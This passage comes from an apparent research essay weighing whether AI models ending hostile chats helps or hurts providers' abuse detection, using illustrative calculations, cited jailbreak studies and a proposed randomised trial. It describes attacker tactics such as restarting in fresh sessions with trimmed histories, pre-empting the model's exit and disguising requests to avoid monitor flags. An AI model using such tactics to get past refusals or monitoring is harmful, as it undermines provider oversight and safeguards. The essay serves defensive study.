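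Anthropic doesn't say whether it deliberately left any of these operators active to watch them. It describes some of their work in detail, but it could have reconstructed those details from stored conversations after finding the operators. If so, Anthropic got much of the benefit of watching without the risk of letting a known attacker continue. This only works if the conversations are still stored when the investigation begins.

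### Closing a chat compared with closing an account

A ban's main advantage is that it makes returning harder. A banned person may need another email address, phone number or payment card, while someone whose chat Claude has closed can return with one click. A ban is therefore more likely to make a half-hearted attacker give up. An exit is useful mainly because it usually keeps an attacker's sessions on one account.

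That advantage is smaller for organised attackers. The person in Bangladesh already had 29 accounts, so ending a conversation in one of them would have kept that account's sessions linked to each other, but not to the other 28 accounts.

An attacker may also be using someone else's account. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, rotating between them to blend in with the owners' traffic. A reviewer would have found the attacker's requests mixed with a legitimate company's work, and a ban would have punished the company. Claude apparently can't close conversations for API users, but the same confusion could arise if someone stole a consumer's login.

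Based on the Facebook engineers' reasoning, a provider can use exits and bans together. The model first ends the chat, which the attacker can see. The provider then reviews the account without telling the attacker, comparing the closed chat with earlier and later sessions. If it decides to ban the account, it can time the ban so that the attacker can't easily tell which session or detector triggered it, as game companies do with ban waves. It should delay the ban only while the model keeps refusing, and act at once if the model starts giving real help in a later session.

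This approach works less well against people who can manage without the provider. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to write software for planning attacks on air defences was also running a separate AI model on an internal network. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write missile guidance software had already built simulation tools that worked offline. Anthropic banned both, but both could continue at least part of their work without Claude. Ending a conversation or banning an account can reduce the help such people get, but the provider will probably learn nothing more about them unless someone else reports their activity.

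## A worked calculation of what an exit gains and loses

When a model ends a hostile chat, defenders lose some information, but reviewers may read more of the remaining record and some attacks may be prevented from succeeding. A simple calculation can show how large each effect must be to outweigh the others. Its numbers are illustrative, although published results support a few of them.

### Information lost and reviews gained

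Suppose an attacker would give up after 20 turns, where a turn is one message and the model's reply. The first ten turns each give defenders 1 unit of information, and the last ten each give half a unit because later turns partly repeat what earlier ones revealed. An uninterrupted session therefore gives them 15 units.

If the model closes the chat after turn 8, defenders have A = 8 units. The attacker opens a new session with probability r = 0.7 and uses the remaining 12 turns there. Four of these go over old ground and teach defenders nothing. The other eight are new and worth B = 5 units, provided that defenders link the two sessions. If they don't, they have a fragment without its beginning, worth only a fraction c = 0.4 of that, or 2 units. With L as the chance of linkage, the expected information is

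I = A + r[L·B + (1 − L)·c·B]

If L is 0.8, this comes to 8 + 0.7 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2) = 11.08 units.

Defenders learn only from sessions that a person or program reviews. If an exit makes review m times as likely, defenders break even when m × I = 15. This assumes that the new session is also m times as likely to be reviewed, which is doubtful if nobody has linked it to the closed session. The last column of the table therefore keeps unlinked sessions at the old review rate.

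| Case | Information after an exit | Break-even increase in review | Break-even if unlinked sessions get no extra review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linkage likely (L = 0.8) | 11.08 | 1.35 times | 1.36 times |
| Linkage unlikely (L = 0.2) | 9.82 | 1.53 times | 1.60 times |
| Attacker never returns | 8 | 1.88 times | 1.88 times |

The exit lowers the raw information in every case. Even if every attacker returned and defenders linked every session, the four repeated turns would limit the total to 13 units.

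A provider that reviews few hostile chats needs only a small increase. Raising the chance of review from 1% to 2% would be enough in all three cases. But a provider that already reviews more than 74% of hostile chats can't break even in the first case, because the chance of review can't exceed 100%. The limits in the other two cases are 65% and 53%. An exit is therefore least useful as an alarm where existing classifiers work well.

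### Adding harm

Suppose that each new turn after the eighth has a 1% chance of getting the attacker prohibited help. Without an exit, there are 12 such turns, so the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99¹², or 11.4%. With an exit, the attacker returns with probability 0.7 and then has only eight new turns, so the probability of success is 0.7 × (1 − 0.99⁸), or 5.4%. If the returning attacker doesn't have to repeat any earlier turns, the probability is 8.0%. Branching the closed chat could bring it close to that figure.

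To compare information with harm, we can ask how many units of information a provider would give up to prevent one success. If the provider reviews every session and linkage is likely, an exit loses 3.92 units and prevents about 0.06 successes. The exit is then worthwhile, even without any extra review, if preventing a success is worth more than 66 units, or a little over four uninterrupted sessions. If the provider reviews only a tenth of its sessions, this threshold falls to 6.6 units. The case for exits is therefore strong when a success would be dangerous and the provider reviews few sessions.

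Pawlick, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Timing in Dynamic and Robust Attacker Engagement During Advanced Persistent Threats*, analysed a similar choice in network defence. Their attacker moves between honeypots and real systems while the defender decides when to eject them. The defender should leave the attacker in a honeypot until there is nothing more to learn. In a real system, the defender should eject the attacker once the remaining information is worth less than a threshold, ω. When honeypots cost nothing to run and yield information quickly, the threshold is

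ω = T·d / (1 − p)

Here T is the time the attacker spends in each system, d is the damage per unit of time in a real system, and p is the share of systems that are real. If the attacker spends 10 minutes in each system and does 1 unit of damage per minute, and 60% of the systems are real, ω is 25 units.

A chat resembles a honeypot while the AI model reliably refuses, but it resembles a real system once the AI model might help. However, Pawlick and colleagues assume that an ejected attacker never comes back, so their mathematical model leaves out the problem of linking a returning attacker to the earlier record.

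### When an exit increases harm

The harm figures assume that a new turn is equally likely to succeed in the old session and in a fresh one. If new turns are more likely to succeed in a fresh session, the exit can increase harm instead of reducing it. When the attacker repeats four turns, the exit increases harm if each new turn in the fresh session has more than a 2.2% chance of success. When the attacker repeats none, the threshold is 1.5%.

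Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, provide evidence that attacks can succeed more easily in a fresh session. They tested automated attacks on six models with 159 harmful tasks, then gave the failed attacks five more turns. Continuing the same conversation raised the overall success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points for one attack method and 14.2 for another. Restarting in a new conversation with a shortened history raised it by 17.4 and 19.2 points, respectively.

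The larger difference is roughly a doubling. If the chance of success per new turn in a fresh session were 2%, the attacker in the model would succeed 10.4% of the time after an exit, almost as often as without one. If the attacker also repeated no turns, it would succeed 15.1% of the time, and the exit would do more harm than good. But the five extra turns in the experiment don't seem to include the replays needed to find a good shortened history. A real attacker would have to use turns to find one or guess.

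Every success in Owiredu-Ashley's small pilot came on the first or second message, which also suggests that the opening of a session matters. If a fresh session gave the attacker an extra chance of success above about 9%, the exit in the model would increase harm. But the easy requests may have succeeded first, leaving the hard ones. Someone with a hard request wouldn't get the pilot's 20% first-message success rate by starting again.

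Reddy and colleagues suggest the opposite, that long conversations weaken a model's defences. If the chance of success on each turn were 0.1% multiplied by the turn's position in its session, reaching 2% at turn 20, the attacker would succeed 16.1% of the time without an exit and 4.6% with one. An exit would prevent more harm than in the original calculation, although an attacker who could branch the conversation would recover much of the position lost to the exit.

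The model also limits the attacker to 20 turns in total, but a persistent attacker may not have such a limit. The Wikipedia records that Niverthi and colleagues searched contained 32,661 pairs of banned and replacement accounts in 8,551 groups, or nearly four pairs per group. Suppose an attacker has a 70% chance of returning after each closed session and gets eight new turns each time. The eventual chance of success rises to 15.3%, compared with 11.4% for one uninterrupted session. This comparison is fair only if the attacker would have stopped after 20 uninterrupted turns. If they would have opened more sessions anyway, the exit accounts for less of the increase.

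### Attackers who learn when the model leaves

Suppose the attacker has worked out when the model will leave, opens a new chat after turn 8, just before the exit, and always continues there. Defenders get 12.4 units of information if the chats are likely to be linked and 10.6 if they are unlikely to be. This is less than they would get from the uninterrupted session, and no exit has occurred to draw a reviewer's attention. The attacker succeeds 7.7% of the time, or 11.4% if there are no earlier steps to repeat in the new chat.

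If an exit doubles the chance of review, it still helps defenders on balance until about 73% of attackers learn to avoid it in this way. When linkage is unlikely, that threshold is about 51%.

Other attackers might stay in the original chat and make their requests less obviously hostile. If the model never leaves, the provider keeps the full 15 units, but its monitors may be less likely to flag the chat. A 20% fall in the chance of review would reduce the record's expected value as much as cutting the record from 15 units to 12.

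### Which numbers have evidence behind them

The assumption of four repeated turns fits the results of Wei and colleagues, who removed the earliest messages from successful automated attacks and reran the rest in a new conversation. On average, about half of the original messages were enough to make the same progress, which would be four out of eight. The attacks had at most five turns, however, so applying the result to eight is an extrapolation.

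The evidence that early turns are worth more is less direct. The best defence Peng and colleagues tested needed only one example of each attack type to stop nearly all new attacks of those types, but the examples were separate successful attacks, not turns in one conversation. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), all but one of the attacking models reached their highest harm score before the tenth and final turn. This suggests that later turns may add less, but also that an exit after turn 8 may come too late to prevent some successful attacks.

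The exit looks much worse if the later turns are more valuable. If the values are reversed, so that each of the first ten turns is worth half a unit and each of the last ten is worth 1, the uninterrupted total is still 15, but the break-even increases in review rise to 1.80, 2.29 and 3.75 times.

Defenders may also learn more from one success than from many refusals. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guard an account with instructions to a language model and try to break into other players' accounts. Players could read every attack on their own account. After a player was successfully attacked and changed their defence, similar attacks succeeded against them 24.5 percentage points less often, relative to other defenders. Adding 10 units for each success to reflect this learning would raise the first break-even figure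 only from 1.35 to about 1.4, because successes are rare in the model.

Nobody appears to have measured the other parameters for chats that a model has closed. Even the Wikipedia study gives no return rate. Providers can sometimes link accounts, as OpenAI (2025) did when it attributed several accounts to one Russian-speaking malware operator, but they can't easily count the links they miss. There is no estimate of how much an unlinked fragment is worth. Ensign and colleagues showed that a model's preference for leaving can signal a jailbreak, but they didn't measure how much more often that signal would lead a provider to review the chat.

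### A trial to measure the rest

Anthropic calls Claude's ability to end chats "an ongoing experiment". A provider could randomise such an experiment to compare ending a chat with silently flagging it.

The software would assign each account to a group when the model first decides to warn the user, because assigning accounts later would mean warning the silent-flag group about a closure that never came. Users in the exit group would get the usual warning, and the chat would close if they continued. In the silent-flag group, the software would record the model's decision, remove it from the context and let the chat continue. Ensign and colleagues similarly removed their question about leaving and the model's answer. Both groups would have the same output filters and the same chance of review, so any difference would come from closing the chat.

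The trial would compare four outcomes:

- **Return.** The provider counts how many people make another prohibited request in a new session. The silent-flag group shows how many would have opened one anyway.
- **Linkage.** Hired testers join both groups with accounts that only the researchers can match. The provider's systems then try to link their sessions, and the share they find estimates L.
- **New tactics.** Reviewers who don't know which group an attacker was in judge whether each later attempt uses an approach missing from that person's earlier sessions.
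- **Harm.** The provider records the first time each attacker obtains prohibited help in any session.

Researchers can analyse harm with survival methods, which estimate the chance of failure at each turn among conversations that haven't failed yet. If that chance is h(u) at turn u, the probability of getting past turn t without a failure is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses this approach for unsafe replies over ten turns, and *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses it for wrong answers over eight. Both stop counting when the conversation ends. In this trial, stopping there would leave out any success in the next session and make exits look safer than they are. The count should start when the software assigns the account and continue through every later session that the provider can link to it. The count would still miss unlinked returns, so the testers'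 results would have to show how many there are.

The design of the 2013 Maryland trial would be better for measuring how much an exit increases the chance of review, which two groups with equal review can't show. According to CrimeSolutions, the trial's four groups received a warning banner, surveillance software, both or neither. A provider could likewise close the chat, flag it, do both or do neither.

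Leaving hostile chats open carries a risk, but companies have accepted similar risks to test their defences. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes how the payments company Stripe can let through a random 5% of the payments its fraud model would have blocked, then see which were fraudulent. Each payment let through counts 20 times in the analysis to represent the others that Stripe blocked. A better version lets through fewer payments as the risk score rises and keeps expected losses within a budget. An AI provider could similarly leave open and silently flag a random sample of the chats it would otherwise close. It could still close every chat about mass-casualty weapons, but the trial would then provide no direct evidence about those chats.

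The trial wouldn't need to be large if the model's harm figures were right. About 340 attackers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 11.4% and 5.4% at the usual 5% significance level. If the chance of success per turn were 0.1% instead of 1%, each group would need about 3,400. Detecting changes in rarer tactics could take more attackers.

Random assignment by account would still miss part of the learning effect, because someone in the exit group might explain in a public forum how to avoid the trigger, and people in the silent-flag group might follow that advice too. To measure that part, the provider could introduce exits in some countries several months before others and compare how attacks change, although people in different countries use the same forums.
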